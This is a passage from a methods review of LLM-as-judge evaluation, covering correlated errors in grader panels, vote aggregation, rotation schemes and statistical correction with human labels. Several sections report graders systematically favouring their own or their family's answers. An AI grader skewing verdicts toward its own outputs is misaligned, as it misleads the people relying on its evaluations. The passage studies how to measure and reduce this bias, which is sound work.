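The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine graders from seven developers: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of four datasets. Three of them test inference between short texts. In MNLI and SNLI, the grader reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each item in these three datasets, and Kohli took their most common label as the truth. The fourth dataset, RewardBench, contains pairs of chatbot answers, one of which is known to be better.

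| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best member | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

For the last row, Kohli simulated panels whose members had the same error rates as the real graders but voted independently. The simulation used separate error rates for items on which people mostly agreed, partly agreed or disagreed, so that items hard for everyone wouldn't count as evidence of dependence. The real panel fell short of the simulated one by 7 to 22 percentage points. On MNLI, shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with ten levels of difficulty instead of three. These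 figures may understate the role of shared difficulty, because the items people disagree on aren't necessarily the ones that are hard for models.

Agreement among the nine was much weaker evidence that a label was correct than it looked. On MNLI, all nine gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, it would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Unanimous labels were still more reliable than split ones, since the majority was wrong on 37% of the remaining items.

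Graders from different developers were only slightly less correlated than graders from the same developer, with average correlations of about 0.39 and 0.44. The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different developers, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. At the other extreme, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of 0.16, which makes that pair worth 1.72 votes, slightly more than the average panel of three. Evaluators therefore have to measure the correlations rather than infer them from who developed the models.

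Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature didn't help either. The panel stayed at about 2.2 effective votes on MNLI. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced this to 1.94 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

### Was the comparison fair?

These are all classification tasks with a short list of permitted answers. If two graders both get a three-way label wrong, they have only two wrong labels to choose from. Graders that write critiques or score essays can go wrong in many more ways, and Kohli acknowledges that correlations may differ on open-ended work.

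Some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible readings that most annotators rejected, and graders that share such a reading will appear to make correlated errors. Kohli deliberately took a third of the inference items from those that divided people most. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine graders got wrong, 36 came from that third, and on average 35% of the human annotators had given the panel's "wrong" answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, which doesn't depend on a divided human vote.

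The comparison with the best member also puts panels at a disadvantage, because Kohli identified that member using the same labels that measured its accuracy. An evaluator without labels would have to guess which member is best. On MNLI, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and the average member 67.5%, so the panel was a clear improvement on a grader picked at random. Picking the grader that did best on other benchmarks may not work either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best member on SNLI and RewardBench, but it scored 68.3% on MNLI, well below the panel.

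This partly reconciles Kohli's result with PoLL's. According to Kohli, PoLL compared its panels with the average member, and panels win that comparison easily because they dilute each member's quirks. PoLL's headline result, that a panel beats one large grader from outside it, is a third comparison. A panel helps protect against choosing a poor grader when nobody knows which is best. With a few hundred labelled items from the task, an evaluator can choose the best member on half of them and compare it with the panel on the other half, which removes the advantage of hindsight.

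### Panels on marking and rubric tasks

Small models show the same pattern when they mark answers as correct or incorrect. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 graders with at most 14 billion parameters on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general reasoning. The graders saw reference answers, and a program decided whether each verdict was right. The best grader, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. The ten possible panels of three from the top five graders scored between 88.82% and 89.61%. The best panel, picked in hindsight, used three times as many calls as Phi-4 and gained 0.06 points, which is less than the standard error of about 0.12 points for these accuracies.

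Badshah and Sajjad's panel of three graders, which also had reference answers, beat its best member because the first two graders were rarely wrong on the same item. Laddha and colleagues' top graders shared most of their mistakes, though the program may have marked a few unusual number formats incorrectly, which would count against every grader at once.

Graders were less accurate when Laddha and colleagues let them debate. Three agents gave verdicts, criticised one another's reasoning and revised their answers for up to five rounds. The most accurate debate used three copies of Qwen3 4B at different temperatures and was right 87.04% of the time, compared with 87.81% for one copy working alone. When the agents were different models, the best debate scored 3.29 points below its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a confident wrong verdict can persuade an agent that was right,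 and that a yes-or-no verdict gives the others little to check. Debate may work better on open-ended tasks.

If models make the same errors because they are built alike, a different kind of grader might make different ones. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* by comparing two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on criteria that people had also graded. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text.

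Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with graded scales, 84 in all. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the expected figure would have been 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human label. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Larger models from the same three developers repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors.

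Confident errors are an extreme sample, and many of them were on items where the human raters disagreed. Across all of Jev's errors, the excess was smaller, at 19 to 34 points on six datasets and 9 on the seventh. It was still large enough that panels taking the median verdict never clearly beat the most accurate single grader.

Panel members can also share a habit that no single error makes obvious, such as giving one-sided verdicts on conflicting evidence. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) had three models check claims against evidence, with "conflicting" as one of the permitted verdicts. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about long use of N-95 masks by people with lung disease. The panel answered "refutes", with an average confidence of 0.96. It gave a one-sided verdict on 28 of 150 claims whose correct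 label was "conflicting".

### Two safety evaluations

A panel may be attractive in safety work because one bad grader could approve a dangerous reply. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond to users with symptoms of psychosis. They turned descriptions of patients from the clinical literature into 16 user messages and collected replies from four chatbots. Two people and three LLM graders then answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of the 64 replies (448 judgments per rater), such as whether the reply validated the user's delusion.

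Agreement with the human consensus, measured by kappa, was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for a Qwen model and 0.56 for Kimi K2. The majority vote of the three reached 0.74. The panel did better than its average member (0.66) and about as well as its best, since a difference of 0.01 is too small to be meaningful with 64 replies. In a panel of three, two weaker graders can outvote the best one whenever they make the same mistake.

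Agreement depended more on the question being graded than on whether a panel or a single grader answered it. The panel's kappa was 0.97 for whether a reply failed to suggest professional help and 0.34 for whether it embellished the delusion. The second question is vaguer, so a tighter criterion might improve agreement more than extra votes would. The human raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, so their consensus may be wrong in places.

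Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, studied panels whose members have known biases. They asked 11 graders, all older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, which of two replies was safer. In one test the replies were identical except that one first apologized for being unable to help, then helped anyway, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the reply with the apology almost every time, with a net win rate of 97 points, while Command R preferred the original by 49 points.

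Graders' biases can point in opposite directions, so Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B in a panel meant to cancel them out. It was more robust than a panel of all the large models or one of all the small models, and its agreement with people was close to the best single grader's. But it remained sensitive to apologies in the replies and the order in which the replies appeared.

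The panel favoured the apologetic copy because two of its three members did, Llama 3 70B by 66 points and Claude 3 Sonnet by 46. Command R Plus was nearly neutral at −2. In comparisons between different models' replies, the majority favoured the first reply because Llama and Command R Plus did, while Claude favoured the second. A majority vote cancels a bias only if the members that have it can't form a majority. Showing each pair in both orders deals with position bias more directly.

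### Weighting the votes

An evaluator who already has the votes can try to combine them better. Kohli tested three established methods:

- **Dawid-Skene** estimates each grader's error rates from the pattern of votes, without labels, and assumes that the graders err independently.
- **Accuracy weighting** gives more say to graders that did better on a labelled sample.
- **Correlation weighting** also uses labels, and reduces the say of graders whose errors overlap with others'.

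The first two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the simulated independent panel. Dawid-Skene achieved that best result on AlphaNLI, where it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, but on MNLI it lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%. Correlation weighting closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on AlphaNLI, so Kohli considers it unstable and leaves it out of the 11% figure. On every dataset except MNLI, the best single grader beat all three methods.

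Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, report much larger gains from modelling the dependence itself. The Ising model comes from physics, where it describes how neighbouring magnets line up. Here the magnets are graders. If $J_j$ is 1 when grader $j$ votes yes and 0 when it votes no, the probability of a set of votes on an item with true label $y$ is

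$$P(J \mid y) \propto \exp\left(\sum_j h_j^{(y)} J_j + \sum_{j<k} W_{jk}^{(y)} J_j J_k\right)$$

Each $h_j$ is a grader's own tendency to vote yes, and each $W_{jk}$ is the extra tendency of two graders to vote yes together. When the $W$ terms are the same for both labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for graders' tendency to vote together. When the $W$ terms differ between labels, agreement between two graders is evidence beyond their individual votes, and it can favor the label they voted against.

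Balasubramanian and colleagues illustrate this with three graders, two of which tend to agree on items of one class and disagree on items of the other. With invented numbers, suppose those two flag replies as follows:

| | Both flag | Only one flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 25% | 70% | 5% |
| Harmless replies | 35% | 10% | 55% |

Three graders can each be right 60% of the time on both harmful and harmless replies. Yet if the two kinds are equally common, 58% of the replies that two of them both flag can be harmless, perhaps because both react to the same alarming word. If the third grader clears such a reply, a majority vote still flags it, but a method that accounts for this pattern would clear it.

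Balasubramanian and colleagues compared the methods on three yes-or-no tasks with ten graders, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek R1:

| Method | Relevance of a passage | Toxicity of a comment | Accuracy of a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 80.4% | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Weighted vote assuming independence | 82.0% | 69.4% | 73.7% |
| Ising, same dependence for both labels | 89.9% | 78.0% | 80.6% |
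| Ising, different dependence for each label | 91.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% |

The gains of 7 to 10 points over the weighted vote aren't directly comparable with Kohli's 11%, because the two studies measure different things. Kohli measures progress towards a hypothetical panel with independent errors, and didn't test an Ising model. Balasubramanian and colleagues measure improvement over voting and don't report the accuracy of the best single grader, so it's unclear whether their method beats using that grader alone. Their simple majority vote is also a weak baseline on summaries, where about half the items were correct and guessing would have scored about 50%. Most of the improvement over that baseline came from the ordinary weighted vote, which corrects for graders that answer yes too often or too rarely.

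The Ising method needs no human labels, but it needs many graded items. Ten graders form 45 pairs, and the fullest version has to estimate 90 pair terms, two for each pair. That version did best on the two tasks with 2,500 and 3,000 items, while the simpler version did slightly better on summaries, which had 1,000. Without labels, the method also can't detect a mistake that all the graders make.

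### When one grader fails outright

Sometimes a grader refuses to answer or returns garbled output, and the software records the failure as a zero. If three graders' scores are 4, 4 and 0, the mean is 2.7, but the median is still 4.

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, extend the median to graders that score several qualities at once. Treating each grader's scores as a point $\mathbf{y}_i$, they use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others:

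$$\arg\min_{\mathbf{z}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \mathbf{z} - \mathbf{y}_i \rVert$$

Taking a separate median for each quality can fail to detect a grader whose scores are each plausible but odd in combination, such as 0 for accuracy and 5 for clarity when the others give about 2.5 for both. The geometric median treats each grader's scores as a single point and reduces the influence of points far from the rest.

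Acharya and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the scores from panels of three with artificial failures. When 30% of the scores became random extremes within the permitted range, the geometric median's typical error on one dataset was 1.18 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with about 1.45 for the mean. With values far outside the range, the mean did hundreds of times worse, but a program that rejects impossible scores would prevent that. With no added failures, the geometric median's error was usually about 1% larger than the mean's, and at most 6.4% larger.

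Real failures were mostly rarer than the artificial ones. Unreadable output averaged 0.6% on one dataset and 3.4% on another, although the smallest model failed on a third of the items in the second. An evaluator can handle many of these failures by recording a failed grade as missing instead of zero. The geometric median is more useful for failures that look like valid scores, and in a panel of three it can withstand only one at a time. It doesn't protect against shared errors. If two of the three graders make the same mistake on a polished but wrong answer and give it the same scores, the geometric median will equal those scores even though the third grader was right.

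## Rotating graders and guarding against self-preference

If all five graders on a panel score every reply, the evaluation needs five times as many calls as it would with a single grader. To avoid the extra calls, the evaluator can assign the replies to the graders in turn, so that each grader scores a fifth of them.

Rotation relies on graders differing mainly by a constant leniency. Suppose that, relative to the panel's average, grader A adds 1 point to every score, B adds nothing and C subtracts 1. If A scores all of a chatbot's replies, the chatbot's average is 1 point too high. If each grader scores a third of them, the three offsets cancel. This correction matters mostly for pointwise scores, since leniency already cancels in pairwise grading.

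### The variance of each scheme

CyclicJudge, the rotation scheme that Zhu and colleagues propose, starts from a model of a single score. When grader $\ell$ scores the tested model's reply $j$ to question $i$, the score is

$$X_{ij\ell} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_{ij} + \gamma_\ell + \varepsilon_{ij\ell}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score the whole panel would give the tested model, $\alpha_i$ is the effect of the question, and $\beta_{ij}$ is how replies to the same question differ. $\gamma_\ell$ is the grader's leniency relative to the panel, so the $\gamma_\ell$ sum to zero across the panel, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else.

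There are $n$ questions, $K$ graders and $B$ grader calls per question, and the last three terms have variances $\sigma^2_\beta$, $\sigma^2_\gamma$ and $\sigma^2_\varepsilon$. The table gives the error variance of the tested model's average score under three ways of allocating the calls, with a single grader for comparison. The last column uses the variances that Zhu and colleagues estimated for Qwen 2.5 7B's replies on MT-Bench (0.266, 0.947 and 1.486), with 80 questions, five graders and five calls per question.

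| Scheme | What each question gets | Variance | Standard error, 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader throughout | Five replies, all scored by the same grader | $\sigma^2_\gamma + \frac{\sigma^2_\beta+\sigma^2_\varepsilon}{nB}$ | 0.98 |
| Every grader on every reply | One reply with five scores | $\frac{K\sigma^2_\beta+\sigma^2_\varepsilon}{nB}$ | 0.084 |
| A random grader for each reply | Five replies with one score each | $\frac{\sigma^2_\beta+\sigma^2_\gamma+\sigma^2_\varepsilon}{nB}$ | 0.082 |
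| Rotation | Five replies, one for each grader | $\frac{\sigma^2_\beta+\sigma^2_\varepsilon}{nB}$ | 0.066 |

Rotation is better than the full panel because it samples five replies to each question instead of one, and better than random assignment because it uses every grader equally often.

Most of the gain comes from using more than one grader. The formulas leave out the variance due to the choice of questions, which is the same under every scheme. With that variance included, the standard errors of the three multi-grader schemes are all between 0.15 and 0.16.

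The comparison also counts only grader calls. At five calls per question, rotation needs five replies from the tested model, while the full panel needs one. The extra replies can be expensive if each is a long conversation. At one call per question, rotation needs no extra replies, and each grader scores 16 of the 80 questions. The evaluator should shuffle the questions first, in case a pattern in their order gives one grader most of the hard ones.

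*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) keeps the total number of grader calls fixed but gives more of them to the replies whose scores vary most. This reduces random noise but not leniency.

### How well rotation reproduces the panel

Zhu and colleagues tested the schemes with five models that served both as graders and as the models under test: Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They scored everything with every grader, then drew 5,000 random samples of the scores under each scheme and checked how often the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice. On MT-Bench the results were:

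| Scheme | Different top model, 5 calls per question | Different top model, 50 calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| One grader throughout | 51.3% | about 50% |
| A random grader for each reply | 32.8% | 6.7% |
| Every grader on every reply | 27.2% | 2.5% |
| Rotation | 20.0% | 0.2% |

These percentages are high partly because the leading models were almost tied. The panel gave Gemini 3 Flash 8.75 out of 10, GPT-5.2 8.72 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.61, so a change of winner often reflects a difference that hardly matters. On MindEval, a set of 50 simulated mental health conversations scored from 1 to 5, Claude led by half a point. A single grader still picked a different winner about 20% of the time, but the other three schemes never did, so the MindEval results are no reason to prefer rotation to a full panel.

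This test compares rotation with the panel's own average. A 20% rate means that rotation disagreed with the full panel 20% of the time, and nobody checked whether the panel was right. If all five graders overrate polished answers, $\mu$ includes that bias and rotation reproduces it. Kohli's results, in which graders from different developers shared many errors, suggest this is a real risk.

Graders' leniency is also less constant than in the model. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient grader on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval. In Sunkavalli's essay study, rewording the rubric changed the graders' ranking by leniency (the rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.56). An evaluator therefore can't measure each grader's leniency once and subtract it everywhere. Rotation works without such an estimate, but only if each grader scores every tested model equally often, on each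 benchmark and with each prompt.

### When a grader scores its own model

The size of a grader's self-preference bias depends on whose answer it is scoring. If a grader adds 0.5 points to its own model's replies and nothing to anyone else's, rotation among five graders shrinks that model's advantage to 0.1 points but doesn't remove it. The ranking would stay the same if every tested model had a grader in the panel with the same bias, but the biases differ in size, and a new model with no grader in the panel would be at a disadvantage. On MindEval, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored itself 0.41 points above the panel's average and every other model below it.

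The obvious remedy is to keep graders away from their own models, but this can upset the balance that rotation depends on. The averages that Zhu and colleagues publish for MT-Bench show how:

| Graders used | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 8.75 | 8.72 |
| All except the model's own | 8.47 | 8.73 |
| Only the three that are neither model | 8.56 | 8.40 |

Dropping each model's own grader puts GPT-5.2 ahead, but mainly because Gemini's grader, the most lenient of the five, still scores GPT-5.2 and no longer scores Gemini. When the same three outside graders score both models, Gemini leads by more than it did with all five. An evaluator who excludes graders should compare each pair of models using only graders that belong to neither.

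### Excluding the whole family

Barring a model from grading its own answers may not be enough to prevent self-preference. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested graders from four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) on pairs of answers from those families. No grader saw its own output. The team collected 9,312 verdicts, covering every pair in both orders.

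Their main contribution is to show which comparison measures the bias. The natural choice is to ask whether a Qwen grader supports Qwen's answers more than other families' answers, but this mixes bias with quality, because Qwen's answers may be better. Awuni and colleagues instead ask whether the Qwen grader supports Qwen's answers more than *other graders* do. The table gives the share of comparisons won, with ties as half a win:

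| | Qwen's answers | Yi's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Support from the family's own grader | 62.0% | 49.7% |
| That grader's support for other families | 46.0% | 50.1% |
| Other graders' support for the same answers | 54.4% | 42.1% |

Comparing the first two rows makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased, but the first and third rows differ by 7.6 percentage points for both. Yi's answers were the weakest of the four, which hid its grader's preference for them in the first comparison.

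Across the four families, the advantage averaged 6.7 points and ranged from 3.4 to 8.4. It didn't shrink when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs. However, 55.4% of verdicts changed with the order of the answers and were counted as ties. Ties dilute any preference, so a panel less sensitive to order might show a larger advantage.

Familiarity may explain part of the effect. Each word piece was about twice as predictable to a grader in text from its own family as in text from other families. Adding this predictability to the regression reduced the family coefficient by 61%. This correlation doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, since good answers may also be easier to predict.

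The winner changed in 18.5% of comparisons when one of the graders shared a model family with one of the candidates, compared with a panel balanced across all four families. Not all of this is family preference, because dropping a family from an otherwise balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes.

### Preference for an answer that is already good

The same method can measure how much a grader favours its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 clinical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a grader ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven graders did. All eight graders favoured their own answers, by amounts ranging from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for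 GPT-5.6 Sol.

How often a grader picks its own answer is a poor measure of self-preference bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the alternatives, but the other graders also ranked it near the top, so its measured bias was only 0.97 places. Its bias could be about one place at most, because the other graders already placed it at about 2.0 on average. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answer above only 30.2% of the alternatives, but placed it 0.73 places higher than the other graders did.

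Holding the answer fixed removes differences in quality from the comparison, but it doesn't show which graders are right. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review, so the outside graders may have undervalued some good answers.

### The argument that it is mostly uncertainty

Some earlier studies measured self-preference by how often a grader chose its own wrong answer over another model's correct one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, published in January, point out that a grader that couldn't answer a question may also be unable to judge other answers to it. Their baseline replaces the grader's wrong answer with a wrong answer from a different model. If $s$ is the probability that the grader chooses the wrong answer over the correct one, self-preference is

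$$s(\text{own wrong answer}) - s(\text{another model's wrong answer})$$

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen2.5 72B had a 62.0% probability of choosing its own wrong answer and a 42.7% probability of choosing other models' wrong answers. Subtracting the second figure as a baseline leaves 19.3 points of self-preference. Llama 3.1 8B had a 35.5% probability of choosing its own wrong answer, and the same subtraction leaves 0.3 points. Across 37,448 pairs from several earlier experiments, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference originally measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant after it was subtracted.

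The 89.6% is less decisive than it seems because the original measure counts every vote for the grader's own wrong answer. A grader that tossed a coin would score 50% on that measure and zero after the correction. The self-preference that remains is what matters, and it was often substantial for larger models. A grader might also choose its own wrong answer because it would make the same mistake whoever wrote the answer. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only models that had given the same wrong answer, and the findings held, though with less precision. Their test controls for question difficulty but covers only answers that are worse than the alternative, so it can't detect a grader that favours its own answer when both are good.

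### Hiding the author

If graders favour answers because they know who wrote them, removing the names should help. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in August in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, using material that carries no writing style. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences, 30 times over, and then graded one another's selections on a seven-point scale. The choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to name the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

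Under blind grading, seven of the ten graders gave their own selections higher average scores. Chae and colleagues then controlled for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each grader, and left out two graders that gave nearly everything the same marks. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points. It was 0.18 with those two graders included, although there was no clear average effect across all ten when the statistical model let the bias differ between graders. The bias varied widely between graders, so an average near zero doesn't mean each one was neutral.

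Chae and colleagues tested the effect of labels by pairing selections that a grader had scored about equally and describing each one either as the grader's own or as another language model's. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the other label, regardless of who had made the selection. In a second test, with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

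Ansari and colleagues found a large bias under blind grading, and naming the models reduced it slightly, by 0.09 places. The two studies probably differ because Ansari's graders read full medical answers, which carry a writing style and clinical opinions, while the other study's graders read selections from a fixed list, which have no style. The labels also differ, and a model name may not identify the grader's own answer as clearly as the words "your own" do. Hiding names is still worth doing because it is easy, but the grader can still see the style and opinions in the text.

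An evaluator can also disguise which model wrote an answer. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, replaced two words in the grader's own answer with synonyms. The graders became less likely to recognise the answer as theirs and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. When the researchers tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having the grader paraphrase its competitor's answer, self-preference rose again. Without a difference in style, the graders apparently chose the answer they agreed with.

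For three of the graders, Roytburg and colleagues reran this reading-comprehension task with their baseline. Only Llama 4 Scout still favoured its own wrong answers, by 6.5 points. Much of the effect that the synonyms reduced may therefore not have been self-preference.

### Changing the prompt or the ratings

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) controls for quality by using only pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. It measures self-preference as how often a grader picks its own answer in both orders, minus how often it picks a given outside answer in comparable pairs that don't include its own. Among 20 models, the result ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others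 and three were close to neutral.

The subtraction corrects for unstable verdicts but not for general preferences for style or length, although Yang and colleagues say it removes those too. They define the subtracted figure as half the share of outside pairs on which the grader gives the same verdict in both orders. A grader that favors bulleted lists and writes them will therefore look self-preferring, even if every other grader favors lists just as much.

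Their remedy is to have the grader choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer chosen on most of the five wins. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average for four models with a strong preference for themselves. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three was less than 20%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help, and Roytburg and colleagues also found mixed results.

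A rubric that lists criteria without making the grader choose on each one may do little to reduce self-preference. Ansari and colleagues' graders favoured themselves by 1.22 places with a rubric and 1.26 without one. A reference answer leaves less room for bias. In Lin's exam study, where most questions had a reference answer, the choice of grader barely affected the scores.

The direction of the bias also varies. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama graders favoured their own families by about 4 and 3 percentage points relative to the other graders, while a Qwen grader marked its own family down by about 3. A fixed penalty on own-family scores would have made the Qwen grader's bias worse. An evaluator can measure the direction of a grader's bias by having outside graders score a sample of the same answers.

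When excluding graders isn't possible, the evaluator can adjust the ratings afterwards. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to pull each grader's ratings towards the panel's consensus, based partly on how closely each answer resembles the grader's own. Before the adjustment, graders rated themselves between 21% below and 56% above the other graders' average. Afterwards the range was 15% below to 4% above, and the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The method needs no human labels but, like rotation, it is vulnerable to a bias that most of the panel shares. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that moving every grader towards the consensus may reinforce such a bias.

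## Correcting the final score with human labels

Comparing graders' verdicts with people's can reveal a bias that every available grader shares, whereas adding, rotating or reweighting graders won't. The evaluator leaves the grader unchanged, measures its error rates on a sample that people have labelled, and adjusts the final score to account for them. The evaluator doesn't need to know why the grader errs, but must assume that its error rates are the same on the sample as on the replies being scored.

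### Working back to the true rate

Rearranging the earlier formula for the expected reported rate gives the true rate $\theta$ in terms of the reported rate $p$:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In the running example, the grader flags 26% of replies and has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, so

$$\theta = \frac{0.26 + 0.9 - 1}{0.9 + 0.9 - 1} = \frac{0.16}{0.8} = 0.20$$

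The grader would flag 10% of replies even if none were harmful. Subtracting that from the reported 26% leaves 16%. Each percentage point of truly harmful replies adds 0.8 points to the reported rate, so dividing 16% by 0.8 gives the true rate of 20%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues applied it to model grading in a paper at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They tested it on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1 mini as the grader and a tenth of the votes as the labelled sample. The correction brought the estimated win rates of all six models closer to the human ones. The 95% intervals contained the human win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

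### What 100 labels can do

The intervals are wide because the evaluator has to estimate the error rates from a small sample. With $n$ graded replies and a separate sample of $m_1$ harmful and $m_0$ harmless labelled ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_1}}{(\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1)^2}$$

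Suppose people label 100 randomly chosen replies. They find 20 harmful ones, of which the grader catches 18, and 80 harmless ones, of which it clears 72. If the corrected rate for 1,000 graded replies is then 20%, its 95% margin is 8.1 points either way. The margin would be 3.4 points if the evaluator knew the grader's error rates exactly. Grading more replies reduces only the uncertainty from sampling those replies, so even an unlimited number would leave a margin of 7.4 points.

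The 100 human labels alone would give a margin of 7.8 points, so the 1,000 graded replies add nothing. Lee and colleagues work out the condition under which the correction does better than human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 85%, however many replies the grader scores. If both are 90%, the correction does better only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, where the answers were easier to tell apart.

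The correction is a poor choice for rare harms. If 2% of replies are harmful, correcting the same grader's score with human labels on 100 random replies gives a margin of error of about 7.8 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for the human labels alone.

Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval under 10 points wide. The corrected rate in that example is zero, so the lower half of the interval is cut off. With the same grader and 200 labels, an uncorrected rate of 50% would give an interval about 21 points wide.

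### When the grader is close to guessing

The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's $J$. If $J$ is zero, the grader flags harmful and harmless replies equally often, and its verdicts contain no information about the true rate. If $J$ is small, the division magnifies every error in the estimates.

Take a grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.55, so that $J$ is 0.1. When 20% of replies are harmful, it flags 47%. With 80 harmless replies in the labelled sample, the estimate of specificity could easily be off by 0.05:

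| Estimated specificity | Corrected rate, $J$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | −60% |
| 0.55 (correct) | 20% |
| 0.60 | 47% |

For the grader in the running example, the same mistake moves the corrected rate only to 15% or 25%.

### Getting more from the same labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the final score without estimating the grader's sensitivity and specificity. In the sample of 100 replies, people find 20 harmful and the grader flags 26, so the grader's rate is 6 points too high. Subtracting 6 points from its 26% rate on the full set gives a corrected rate of 20%.

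A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the human rate in the sample and uses the grader to judge whether the sample is typical:

$$\hat\theta = \text{human rate in sample} + \lambda\,(\text{grader's rate on full set} - \text{grader's rate on sample})$$

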